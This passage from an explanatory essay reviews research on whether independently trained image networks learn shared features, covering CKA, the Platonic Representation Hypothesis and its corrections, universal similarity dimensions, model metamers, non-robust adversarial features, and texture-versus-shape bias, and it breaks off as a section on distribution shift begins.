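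To test the measure, they trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy, which should be the one at the same depth. CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for several versions of canonical correlation analysis, an older method that ignores stretching.

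This is good evidence that separately trained convolutional networks develop similar patterns of image similarity at each depth, although earlier researchers had found little in common. But the corresponding layer only has to be more similar than the other eight (the test left out the final layer), so the test doesn't measure how similar it is. Kornblith and colleagues also compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, and found that only the early layers were similar. Untrained networks were much less similar to the trained ones, so the similarity in the early layers comes from training.

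Two layers can also have a high CKA and still differ a lot, because the measure gives most weight to the directions in which each layer varies most. Suppose two layers share one direction with a variance of 100, and each also has 50 directions of its own with a variance of 1. A third of each layer's variance, and 50 of its 51 directions, have no counterpart in the other layer, yet CKA is $100^2/(100^2+50)$, or 0.995. Something like this happened in the CIFAR-10 networks, where two networks shared only about ten dimensions, one for each class, in the 64-unit layer just before the readout.

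### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different tasks, even some trained only on images and others only on text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from its shadows. In this analogy, photographs and captions are the shadows, and the networks supposedly recover the world that casts them.

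Their measure compares neighbours. For each image $i$, it takes the $k$ images closest to it in each network, $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and averages the share that the two lists have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

If three of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, that photograph contributes 0.3.

Huh and colleagues applied this to 78 vision models, using photographs of places. They grouped the models by how many tasks in a standard visual set each could do well, then measured the agreement within each group. The most capable models agreed with each other most, while the weak ones varied. They also compared vision models with language models trained only on text, giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours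 agreed with those of the vision models.

Huh and colleagues explain this convergence by arguing that every task rules out some representations, so fewer representations work for a hundred tasks than for ten. Networks that learn more tasks therefore have fewer options and should develop more similar representations. Adding tasks can only shrink the set of options, but a smaller set may still contain very different representations, so the argument makes convergence plausible without implying a single endpoint. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that convergence is limited because different senses carry different information. Touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, so a network trained on touch couldn't match one trained on photographs in every respect.

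### How width and depth inflate the scores

Larger networks might also appear more similar for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two such reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

The first is width, the number of units in a layer. With a limited number of images, CKA is above zero even for two layers of independent random noise, and it rises with width. For two such layers with $d$ units each and $n$ images, CKA is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 images, that is 0.5 for 1,024 units and 0.89 for 8,192. The effect is smaller in real layers, because their variation is concentrated in fewer directions than that of noise, but it still raises the scores of wide networks. Width has little effect on neighbour overlap, because two random lists of ten neighbours out of 1,023 other images share about 1% of their entries however many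 units the networks have.

The second reason is depth. Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance results tends to be higher than the highest of 144, so deeper networks look more alike.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the images in one network, so that a picture of a spaniel in the first is paired with, say, a picture of a bridge in the second. They do this many times, recalculate the score each time, and find the threshold $\tau$ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

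$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, and a perfect score stays at 1. When they report the maximum over all pairs of layers, they also take the maximum in each shuffled version.

They then repeated the comparison of vision and language models with 204 pairs of models and 1,024 captioned pictures. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and they found no systematic rise in corrected CKA with model size. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which images are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry or even on the distances between neighbours. For example, one network might place a spaniel at distances of 1, 2 and 10 from a beagle, a cat and a bus, while another places it at 1, 9 and 10. The order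 is the same in both, but the cat is nearly as close as the beagle in the first and nearly as far away as the bus in the second.

This debate continues. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026) points out that CKA and neighbour overlap differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that correcting for the choice of the best pair of layers can itself remove the rising trend in CKA. If they are right, whether the overall geometry converges remains an open question.

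The criticism weakens the evidence from image networks less than it may seem to. Gröger and colleagues compared representations of pictures with representations of text, and Huh and colleagues had compared their 78 vision models by neighbour overlap, the kind of measure whose results persist after the correction. Inflation from width might partly explain another finding by Kornblith and colleagues, that CKA between networks approaches 1 as their layers get wider. It is less likely to explain CKA's success at matching layers, since inflation alone would make the widest layer the best match for every other layer.

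### Fifty dimensions for each of 162 networks

CKA and neighbour overlap each reduce the comparison of two layers to one number, which doesn't show what the layers have in common. Two networks could score 0.6 because both group animals together or because both group red things together. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) split each network's pattern of similarities between images into separate dimensions and looked for each dimension in the other networks. They compared 162 vision models, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers.

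1. They gave every network the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded the representation in the layer before the readout.
2. They turned the distance between each pair of photographs into a similarity between 0 and 1, using a bell curve, so that only fairly close pairs get a high value.
3. They approximated this table of similarities, $S$, by $WW^{\mathsf T}$, where $W$ gives each photograph 50 numbers, none of them negative.
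4. They matched the 50 dimensions of each network one to one with those of every other network.

In step 3, two photographs count as similar if both are high on the same dimensions. If a pizza has 0.9 on one dimension and a salad has 0.8, that dimension adds 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to their similarity. The numbers must be positive because one could otherwise rotate the dimensions without changing any similarities, as with the cubes and eggs. Most rotations would make some of the numbers negative, so this requirement rules them out. The method starts from distances, which are the same in networks A and B, so it would find the same dimensions in both.

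A dimension is now a list of 22,248 numbers, one per photograph, and can be compared directly with a dimension from another network. The universality score of dimension $k$ in network $m$ is the average squared cosine with its partners in the other 161 networks:

$$u_{m,k} = \frac{1}{161}\sum_{m'\neq m}\cos^2\left(w_{m,k},\ w_{m',\pi(k)}\right),$$

where $\pi(k)$ is the partner. Two lists of positive numbers always have a positive cosine, even if they are unrelated. Mahner and colleagues therefore shuffled the photographs in the other network 1,000 times, took the value that 5% of the shuffled matches exceeded, and rescaled the scores so that this value became 0, much as in the correction for CKA. If two dimensions have a cosine of 0.8 and the threshold is 0.1, their match counts as (0.64 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.6.

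The 8,100 dimensions scored between almost 0 and 0.54. To estimate the highest realistic score, the researchers repeated the factorisation of each network from different random starting points and compared the results in the same way. The median agreement was 0.84, so the most universal dimensions reached 64% of this ceiling. The ceiling is generous because the repeated factorisations used the same trained network. Retraining a network from new random weights would probably give lower agreement, and 0.54 would then be a larger share of the ceiling.

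The score is also an average, so a dimension with a score of 0.5 could have a moderately good match in every network or an excellent match in half of them. Determining whether a dimension forms "reliably", in the sense of *Zoom In*, would require looking at the individual matches.

The next table gives average scores for trained networks and several controls.

| Source of the dimensions | Compared with | Average score |
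|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | Trained networks | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | Trained networks | 0.047 |
| Raw pixels | Trained networks | 0.031 |
| Random noise | Trained networks | 0.030 |
| Untrained networks | Untrained networks | 0.223 |

The first four rows show that the dimensions trained networks share come from training, because they are largely absent from both the pixels and an untrained network. The last row shows that networks with random weights agree with each other about as much as trained ones do, though on quite different dimensions. Similar designs applied to the same photographs are evidently enough to produce some agreement. A universality score of 0.2 is therefore not by itself evidence that networks have learned the same thing, and trained networks must be compared with untrained ones.

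### What the shared dimensions contain

Mahner and colleagues showed people the 64 photographs that scored highest on each of 1,059 dimensions, chosen to represent the whole set, and asked whether the photographs shared an object or concept, a visual appearance, both, or neither. People found nothing in common for 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. For 80% of the most universal dimensions, they found a shared concept, typically something like food, animals or plants, with or without a shared appearance.

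Most of the dimensions that belong to only one network are reproducible properties of that network. When the researchers repeated the factorisation of the same network, three quarters of the dimensions scored above 0.75 for stability. The least stable scored only 0.23, and a few of the uninterpretable dimensions are probably failures of the factorisation, which would explain why those few don't recur in other networks.

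The labels also depend on people's opinions, and two random halves of the raters chose the same majority label only 57% of the time. But a measure that doesn't need raters gave a similar result. In the most universal tenth of the dimensions, about 78% of the variation was between kinds of object, so all 12 photographs of a teapot got similar values. In the least universal tenth, about 71% was between photographs of the same kind of object.

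One would most expect to find object categories in the layer before the readout, since most of these networks were trained to name objects. When the researchers repeated the analysis nearer the input, average universality was higher, at 0.377 a tenth of the way through the network, but raters labelled only 3% of the dimensions there as purely conceptual. The higher universality fits the evidence from filters and units that networks have most in common in their early layers. However, scores at different depths aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers scored each depth against its own set of layers.

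The dimensions found only in one network affect which images it treats as alike about as much as the dimensions it shares with other networks. Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the remaining 49 reproduced the network's similarities. The loss was almost unrelated to the removed dimension's universality, with a correlation of 0.01 over all dimensions. This counts against the strong version of universality, in which the differences between networks are minor noise around a common core. The experiment doesn't show which dimensions the networks use to classify images, because the researchers removed dimensions from the table of similarities and not from the working network.

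### Architecture, task and training data

Convolutional networks should differ from transformers if convolution itself produces the shared dimensions. Among 64 networks trained to classify the same ImageNet photographs, Mahner and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of architecture on universality. They estimate that architecture explains 7% of its variation, but the uncertainty ranges from 0% to 29%, so a moderate effect is still possible.

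Training tasks made a clearer difference. The collection included 25 convolutional networks of the same design, ResNet-50, trained on the same images for different tasks, such as removing noise, estimating depth or recognising objects. Average scores for groups of tasks ranged from 0.05 to 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the whole collection. Recognising objects and scenes gave the highest scores, and removing noise the lowest. In a separate comparison of four networks of another design, one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while two trained on varied photographs of objects scored just over 0.10.

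The paper concludes that no single design choice accounts for universality. That seems right for the collection as a whole, but these results are also evidence against the claim that any network trained on photographs will learn the same dimensions. Grouping pizzas with salads does little to help a network estimate depth. The universality score also depends on which networks are in the collection. Most of the 162 networks were trained on tasks that depend on recognizing objects, so few of them are similar to a depth network. If the collection had contained 130 depth networks, its universal dimensions might have been about surfaces and distances.

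Universality had no reliable relationship with a network's size or its accuracy on ImageNet. This appears to conflict with Huh and colleagues' finding that capable models are more alike, but they measured capability across many tasks, and a network can be slightly better at ImageNet without being good at many tasks. Networks trained on narrow tasks had low universality scores, which fits the idea that breadth makes networks more alike. Settling this would require comparing both measures of capability on the same networks.

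### Monkeys and people

Networks might share dimensions because the visual world has a structure that any good visual system picks up. If so, animals should share these dimensions too. Mahner and colleagues tested this with recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. The recordings were made while the monkeys looked at the same 22,248 photographs. For each network, the researchers predicted the activity at each recording site from a weighted sum of the network's 50 dimensions. Networks with more universal dimensions predicted the recordings better, with a correlation of 0.74 across the 162 networks. Within a network, the 25 most universal dimensions also predicted the recordings better than the other 25.

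The results for human judgments were similar. In an earlier experiment, people picked the odd one out of three objects, more than four million times in total. The universal half of a network's dimensions matched their choices 42% of the time and the other half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The difference is consistent but not large.

Universal dimensions tend to separate kinds of object, such as animals and furniture, and this alone could explain the match with monkeys. After the researchers adjusted for how strongly each network's dimensions followed object categories, the correlation with the monkey recordings stayed at about 0.76, while the correlation with human choices fell from 0.76 to 0.58. Categories therefore explain part of the agreement with people and apparently little of the agreement with monkeys.

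Chen and Bonner (2025) found much the same in human brains. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, they measured how well each dimension of a network could be predicted from other networks, and how well it could be predicted from brain scans of people looking at photographs. The dimensions that many networks shared also best matched human visual cortex. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

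These results are stronger than agreement among networks alone, but they are still correlations over photographs that people took or chose. A brain and a network could rank these photographs in the same order while responding to different properties that occur together in ordinary scenes, as fur and dogs do.

### The same output from different internals

Similar behaviour between networks is even weaker evidence. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of small networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent to reproduce the same picture.

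The evolved and trained networks produced practically identical pictures, but their internal units differed. In the evolved networks, units tended to correspond to sensible parts or symmetries of the picture, and changing a single weight could alter something meaningful, such as the mouth of a skull. In the trained networks, the same information was scattered over many units, and changing a weight usually just distorted the picture.

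These networks don't recognise images, and the two in each pair were trained by very different methods, so the experiment isn't evidence that two convolutional networks trained in the same way will differ. It does show that networks with identical output can have very different internals. CKA and the 162-network comparison avoid this problem by comparing internal layers, but they have a similar weakness because they compare only how those layers respond to photographs.

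### Images that only one network recognises

The strongest evidence against universality comes from images other than photographs, such as those studied in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023). In the study of colour, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to a person. Similarly, a model metamer is an image that differs from a photograph but produces the same activations in some layer of a network.

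To make a metamer, the researchers recorded a layer's activations for a natural photograph, started from random noise, and adjusted the pixels until the noise produced nearly the same activations. The network's later layers then respond almost identically to the two images, so the network gives them the same label. The researchers asked people to choose which of 16 categories each image showed. People could often recognise metamers made from early layers, but those made from late layers often looked like meaningless patterns.

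Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too, and they mostly failed on the same ones as people. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network is insensitive to certain changes to an image that affect both people and other networks. Some changes to the training, such as including images altered to fool the network, made metamers more recognisable but didn't remove the problem.

Networks that respond similarly to thousands of photographs can still respond very differently to these images, as a small example shows. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, $p$ and $q$, which are equal in every photograph. Network 1 outputs $p$ and network 2 outputs $q$. Their outputs on photographs are identical, so CKA is 1, every image has the same neighbours in both networks, and each dimension of one exactly matches a dimension of the other. But the image (5, 0) is a metamer of the photograph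 (5, 5) only for network 1, which outputs 5 for both. Network 2 outputs 5 for the photograph and 0 for the other image. If $p$ and $q$ varied independently over the test images, CKA between the same two networks would be 0.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, while the last representation in ResNet-50 has 2,048, so almost any given set of activations must correspond to a vast number of images. Photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible images, and training only constrains how a network treats images that resemble them. Two networks can therefore respond alike to those images but be insensitive to different changes in other images.

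The same reasoning makes metamers a very demanding test. Two networks pass only if they ignore the same changes in almost every direction in which photographs never vary, because the search for metamers can use any direction in which the networks differ. Two networks can share many dimensions on photographs, as the 162 networks do, and still fail. Mahner and colleagues repeated their analysis with ObjectNet, a set of objects photographed from unusual angles in cluttered rooms, and the ranking of networks by universality stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.81. But ObjectNet consists of photographs of everyday objects, in which most of the properties that normally occur together still do.

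## Features as any signal that predicts the label

Many properties that occur together in photographs also correlate with a particular label, and a network can use any of them to predict that label. "Feature" can mean any such signal, whether or not people can see it. Unlike a unit or a direction, a predictive signal belongs to the images and exists even if no network uses it. The claim that features recur must therefore mean that separately trained networks use the same signals to predict the same labels.

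### Signals that tiny changes can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave exact definitions for a task with two labels, +1 and −1. They start from the broadest definition of a feature, any function $f$ of the image, and shift and scale it to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if, for some $\rho > 0$,

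$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right] \ge \rho,$$

where $y$ is the label of image $x$. If both labels are equally common, this average is the correlation between the feature and the label. The feature is robustly useful if it still goes with the label after the worst possible small change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma,$$

for some $\gamma > 0$. Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes, usually ones too small to notice. A useful feature is non-robust if small changes can make this average negative.

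An invisible change can reverse a signal that predicts the label well, because the signal can consist of tiny differences spread across the whole image. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, three for each pixel. Suppose a feature gives each number a plus or minus sign, in a fixed pattern that looks random, and adds them up. In photographs of dogs, the numbers are on average 0.005 higher where the sign is plus and 0.005 lower where it is minus, and in photographs of trucks the reverse is true. If the numbers otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, the sum averages 15.4 for dogs and −15.4 for trucks, with a standard deviation of 11.1. Its sign then gives the right label about 92% of the time, and its correlation with the label is 0.81.

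Nobody could see a shift of 0.005, which is little more than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. But changing every number by 0.01 against the pattern moves the average sum for dogs to −15.4 and the correlation to −0.81. A change of 0.01 can't reverse the outline of a dog, which usually consists of much larger differences in brightness. Real photographs are less simple than this example, because neighbouring pixels vary together.

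An adversarial example is an image with a small change that makes a network misclassify it. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks make these errors because they rely on non-robust signals that predict the label. Many researchers had regarded the errors as flaws of the networks, caused by overfitting or by the huge number of possible images.

### Training on labels that look wrong

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only non-robust signals matched the labels. They changed each training photograph very slightly, so that an ordinary trained network assigned it to a different class, and then labelled it with that class. A picture labelled "frog" might still look like an ordinary dog to a person. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

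The new labels were either random or set by a fixed rule that gave each class the label of the next class in the list. The table gives accuracy on normal photographs.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed photographs, labels from the fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

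The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret than the Restricted ImageNet results, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size and guessing gives 10% accuracy. Restricted ImageNet combines 203 ImageNet classes into nine groups of very different sizes, and 118 of the 203 classes are dogs.

The fixed rule is the harder test. It gave every training picture of a dog the label "frog", so a network that learned only from what people can see would label every normal dog a frog and score 0%. The new network gave 43.7% of the normal photographs the correct label and only 16.2% the label from the rule. Ilyas and colleagues also made the changes with a network they had trained to withstand small changes. A new network trained on those pictures gave 5.8% of the normal photographs the correct label and 65.5% the label from the rule, presumably because the changes no longer contained useful signals,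 leaving only the visible content to learn from.

The results for random labels are slightly weaker evidence. With the resistant network, accuracy was still 25.2%, well above guessing, so the small changes may add traces of visible content that match the new label. Some of the 63.3% could come from these traces. Under the fixed rule, the visible content of the original photographs counts against the correct answer, so this explanation is much less likely for the 43.7%.

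### Invisible signals that recur

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, including ones with different designs. Shared non-robust signals would explain this, since a change that reverses a signal affects every network that uses it. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on pictures they had changed and relabelled using a ResNet-50. The better a design learned from these pictures, the more often adversarial examples for the ResNet-50 also fooled ordinary networks of that design. Five designs are a small sample, but the result supports the idea that separately trained networks use some of the same invisible signals.

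Some adversarial examples don't depend on a shared signal. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't transfer to other networks and are useless for training a good classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one set of weights. Transfer between networks is therefore better evidence of a shared signal than the existence of adversarial examples.

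Recurrence therefore doesn't show that a feature is meaningful to people. A predictive signal found in twenty networks could be something like fur or wheels, or it could equally be a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels. Likewise, a universal similarity dimension that raters called "dogs" might depend partly on a faint pattern that is correlated with dogs.

Signals described as "invisible" may still be related to things people recognise. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust signals respond to small but highly predictive pieces of familiar patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, some recurring signals would be fragments of meaningful features, even though the changes that exploit them look like noise.

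### Signals that serve only one training task

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object that a signal can help a network classify images without telling us much about them. If someone put a small mark in the corner of every dog photograph, a network could classify the dogs perfectly by detecting the mark. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore count a feature as truly useful only if networks can also learn from it when training for other tasks.

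They used another pair of datasets that Ilyas and colleagues had devised. To make a non-robust training image for "dog", one starts from an unrelated photograph instead of noise and adjusts it until it is an ordinary network's metamer of a real dog photograph. The result still looks like the unrelated photograph but has the label "dog". In the original study, a network trained on such images scored 87.7% on normal CIFAR-10 photographs. One makes the robust dataset the same way, but with a network that withstands small changes to its input, and the adjusted image then looks much more like a dog.

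In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li and colleagues trained networks on both datasets for four tasks. One was ordinary classification, and the other three don't use labels: recognising altered versions of the same picture (contrastive learning), filling in hidden patches (masked image modelling) and removing added noise (diffusion). The researchers then fitted a linear readout to each network's representation and tested it on normal photographs. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results as a proportion of the accuracy that the same kind of training reaches on the original photographs.

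| Training task | Robust dataset | Non-robust dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Classification with labels | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.791 | 0.433 |
| Masked image modelling | 0.896 | 0.307 |
| Diffusion | 0.831 | 0.512 |

The non-robust dataset was slightly better than the robust one for classification but far worse for every other task. For example, if contrastive learning reached 80% accuracy with the original photographs, it would reach about 35% with the non-robust dataset. Conversely, images that carried the non-robust signals of a contrastive network gave 60.0% accuracy with contrastive training but only 18.7% when training used labels. Adversarial examples also transferred well between networks of different designs trained to classify, but poorly between networks trained for different tasks, even if the networks had the same design.

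Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one type of training. I think their results are good evidence that such signals are less widely useful than visible ones, but not that they are unreal. Low scores on the tasks without labels are partly to be expected, because the visible content of a non-robust image comes from an unrelated photograph. A network trained to fill in hidden patches can do well by representing that content, and it gains little from also representing a faint signal. The signals also helped networks classify unaltered photographs, so those photographs must contain them.

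The results limit the recurrence claim, because networks with different designs share many non-robust signals when trained for the same task, but apparently far fewer when trained for different tasks. This fits the previous section's comparison of ResNet-50 networks, where the training task affected which similarity dimensions the networks shared.

### Classifying pictures by their patches

People may also see a predictive signal but not use it. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) showed that a network can classify most ImageNet photographs without information about how an object's parts fit together. In the textbook account, by contrast, a network recognises an object by assembling its parts.

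BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which most of the 3 by 3 filters are replaced with 1 by 1 filters, so that each position in the last convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the image. The network calculates a score for every class from each patch, then averages each class's scores over all patches. Moving the patches around would leave the averages unchanged. For the same reason, five loose wheels would provide more evidence for "bicycle" than a normal bicycle would.

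The network's top five answers included the correct label for 87.6% of photographs with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, and for 80.5% with patches of 17 by 17 pixels, about the same as AlexNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 93%.

The design makes it easy to see which patches matter. The network recognised tench largely by the angler's fingers in front of a greenish background. The fingers help predict the label "tench" in ImageNet, though they aren't part of the fish. The network recognised book jackets by their lettering, and so confused them with T-shirts and websites that had text on them.

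BagNets can't use the arrangement of parts, so their accuracy shows only that ImageNet hardly requires it. To find out whether ordinary networks use it, Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with a method that keeps local patterns but destroys the overall layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognise. Brendel and Bethge also covered parts of an image, one at a time and then together. In VGG-16, parts more than about 30 pixels apart had nearly independent effects on the answer. Deeper and more accurate networks combined distant parts more, so they resemble BagNets less than VGG-16 does.

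### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested directly whether networks prefer texture or shape. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the style of another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues. One has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People and four networks had to assign each image to one of 16 categories. The shape bias is

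$$\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}},$$

where $N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $N_{\text{texture}}$ the number that match the texture.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The four networks differ considerably in design, so their shared preference for texture is a kind of recurrence, although AlexNet's is slight. The preference seems to depend on the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and another ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%. To check that they had removed the local signals, they also trained a BagNet with 9 by 9 patches on the repainted images. Its top five answers included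 the correct label for only 10.0% of these images, compared with 70.0% when they trained and tested it on ordinary ImageNet.

The way researchers present the same photographs during training also affects whether networks prefer texture or shape. Most use random crops, enlarging a randomly chosen part of each photograph at every step. This is a form of data augmentation, or artificially varying the training images. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) that random crops increase the preference for texture and centred crops reduce it. A likely reason is that a random crop of a cat often shows plenty of fur but not the whole outline. When they also distorted the colours and added blur and noise during training, networks chose shape more often than texture, with a shape bias as high as 62.2%. The four earlier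 networks may therefore agree largely because researchers trained them in similar ways.

The shape bias can also mislead because it leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. A network that gives 40 shape answers, 60 texture answers and 900 others has a shape bias of 40%, the same as one that gives 400 shape answers and 600 texture answers. Geirhos and colleagues note that both people and networks failed to recognise either cue in a substantial share of the images.

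### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the whole account. They identify three problems with the conflict images and the way people responded to them. The "texture" often includes colour and parts of the source object's outline, a problem that *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also illustrates. The texture covers the background as well as the object, which gives it an advantage in a network that adds up local evidence. People answered by clicking icons that showed an outline for each category, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

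Their alternative is to weaken one cue and measure how much accuracy falls. They chose 50 photographs for each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had recognised with great confidence. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the tiles, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from a list of names instead of icons. Twelve networks, eight of them convolutional, classified the same pictures. The table gives the percentage of normal accuracy that remained.

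| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and aren't inherently biased towards texture. The two versions of ResNet-50 support the second claim, since better training more than doubled the accuracy remaining after the 6 by 6 shuffle. But modern training often includes pasting or erasing rectangles in the images, which may have prepared the network for pictures made of tiles.

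The evidence that local shape matters more than texture is weaker than it looks in the table. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in place, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape, so a network that relied equally on both would lose more accuracy from the shuffle. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the tiles. To measure their effect, the researchers drew the edges from shuffled pictures onto unshuffled ones. With an 8 by 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54.0% of its accuracy with the edges alone and 6.9% with real shuffling. The edges therefore account for a large part of the loss, but not all of it.

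These problems matter less for the comparison between people and networks, because both were tested on the same pictures. People did much better than the basic ResNet-50 when local shape was disrupted and when texture was reduced.

The results conflict with BagNets less than the papers' titles suggest. The tiles in the 6 by 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of 33 by 33 pixel patches would fit inside a single tile. The shuffle therefore cuts through nearly all the patches a BagNet uses, and would probably harm a BagNet too. Some of the disagreement is also about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture filled with bottles as a bottle texture, although each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would presumably say the picture contains a lot of local shape. Both groups could be describing networks that rely on patterns a few dozen pixels across.

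Burgert and colleagues also trained the same design, ResNet-50, on fifteen datasets from three fields. Networks trained on everyday photographs depended most on local shape. Those trained on medical images tended to depend more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images more on texture. Each field had exceptions, such as chest X-rays, which have no colour to remove. Within ImageNet, about 88% of classes depended more on local shape than on texture, though some, including zebras, spiders' webs and guacamole, depended unusually little on local shape. The signals a network relies on therefore seem to depend more on what predicts the labels in its training images than on the use of convolution.

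### What a forced choice measures

A network's answer to a picture of a cat with elephant skin shows whether shape or texture has more influence when the two disagree, but not whether the network also detects the other cue. Suppose a network gives each class 1.0 points if the shape matches and 1.1 points if the texture matches. The cat with elephant skin gets 1.0 for "cat" and 1.1 for "elephant", so the network answers "elephant" every time and has a shape bias of 0%. A second network that gives 1.1 points for texture and none for shape also has a shape bias of 0%, so the experiment can't distinguish the two networks even though only the first detects shape.

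Removing the texture does distinguish the two networks. The first still gives "cat" 1.0 points and every other class 0, so it answers correctly, while the second has no cue left to use. But suppression can also miss a cue that a network detects and uses, because it only measures whether the network needs that cue. If one removes the shape instead, both networks still answer correctly, because texture alone is enough for each. The test therefore misses the first network's use of shape, which contributes nearly half of its score for a normal cat.

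Testing whether a network detects shape at all requires examining its hidden layers, for example by training a new readout to identify the shape category from one of them. Burgert and colleagues cite studies that found shape information in networks' deeper layers, even though the networks didn't consistently use it to classify images.

The texture-bias results are therefore weak evidence against recurring shape detectors. The ResNet-50 with a shape bias of 22% and the one with 81% might contain many of the same units for curves and outlines, and differ mainly in how much weight later layers give them. They might also have learned different units, since Geirhos and colleagues trained the whole second network on the repainted images. One could test this by freezing every layer of the ordinary ResNet-50 except the readout, and training a new readout on the repainted images. If this made it nearly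 as accurate as the network trained entirely on those images, the ordinary network must already have represented most of the shape information needed to classify them.

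## When learned features fail outside the training domain

Repainting ImageNet creates a distribution shift, a difference between a network's training images and its test images. Accuracy often falls a long way after such a shift, even when people still find the images easy to recognize. Some researchers conclude that the networks never learned features of the visual world.

1. A network that had learned such features, for example what a coyote looks like, would still detect them in a new setting.
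2. In new settings, the accuracy of image-recognition networks falls steeply.
3. These networks have therefore not learned such features.

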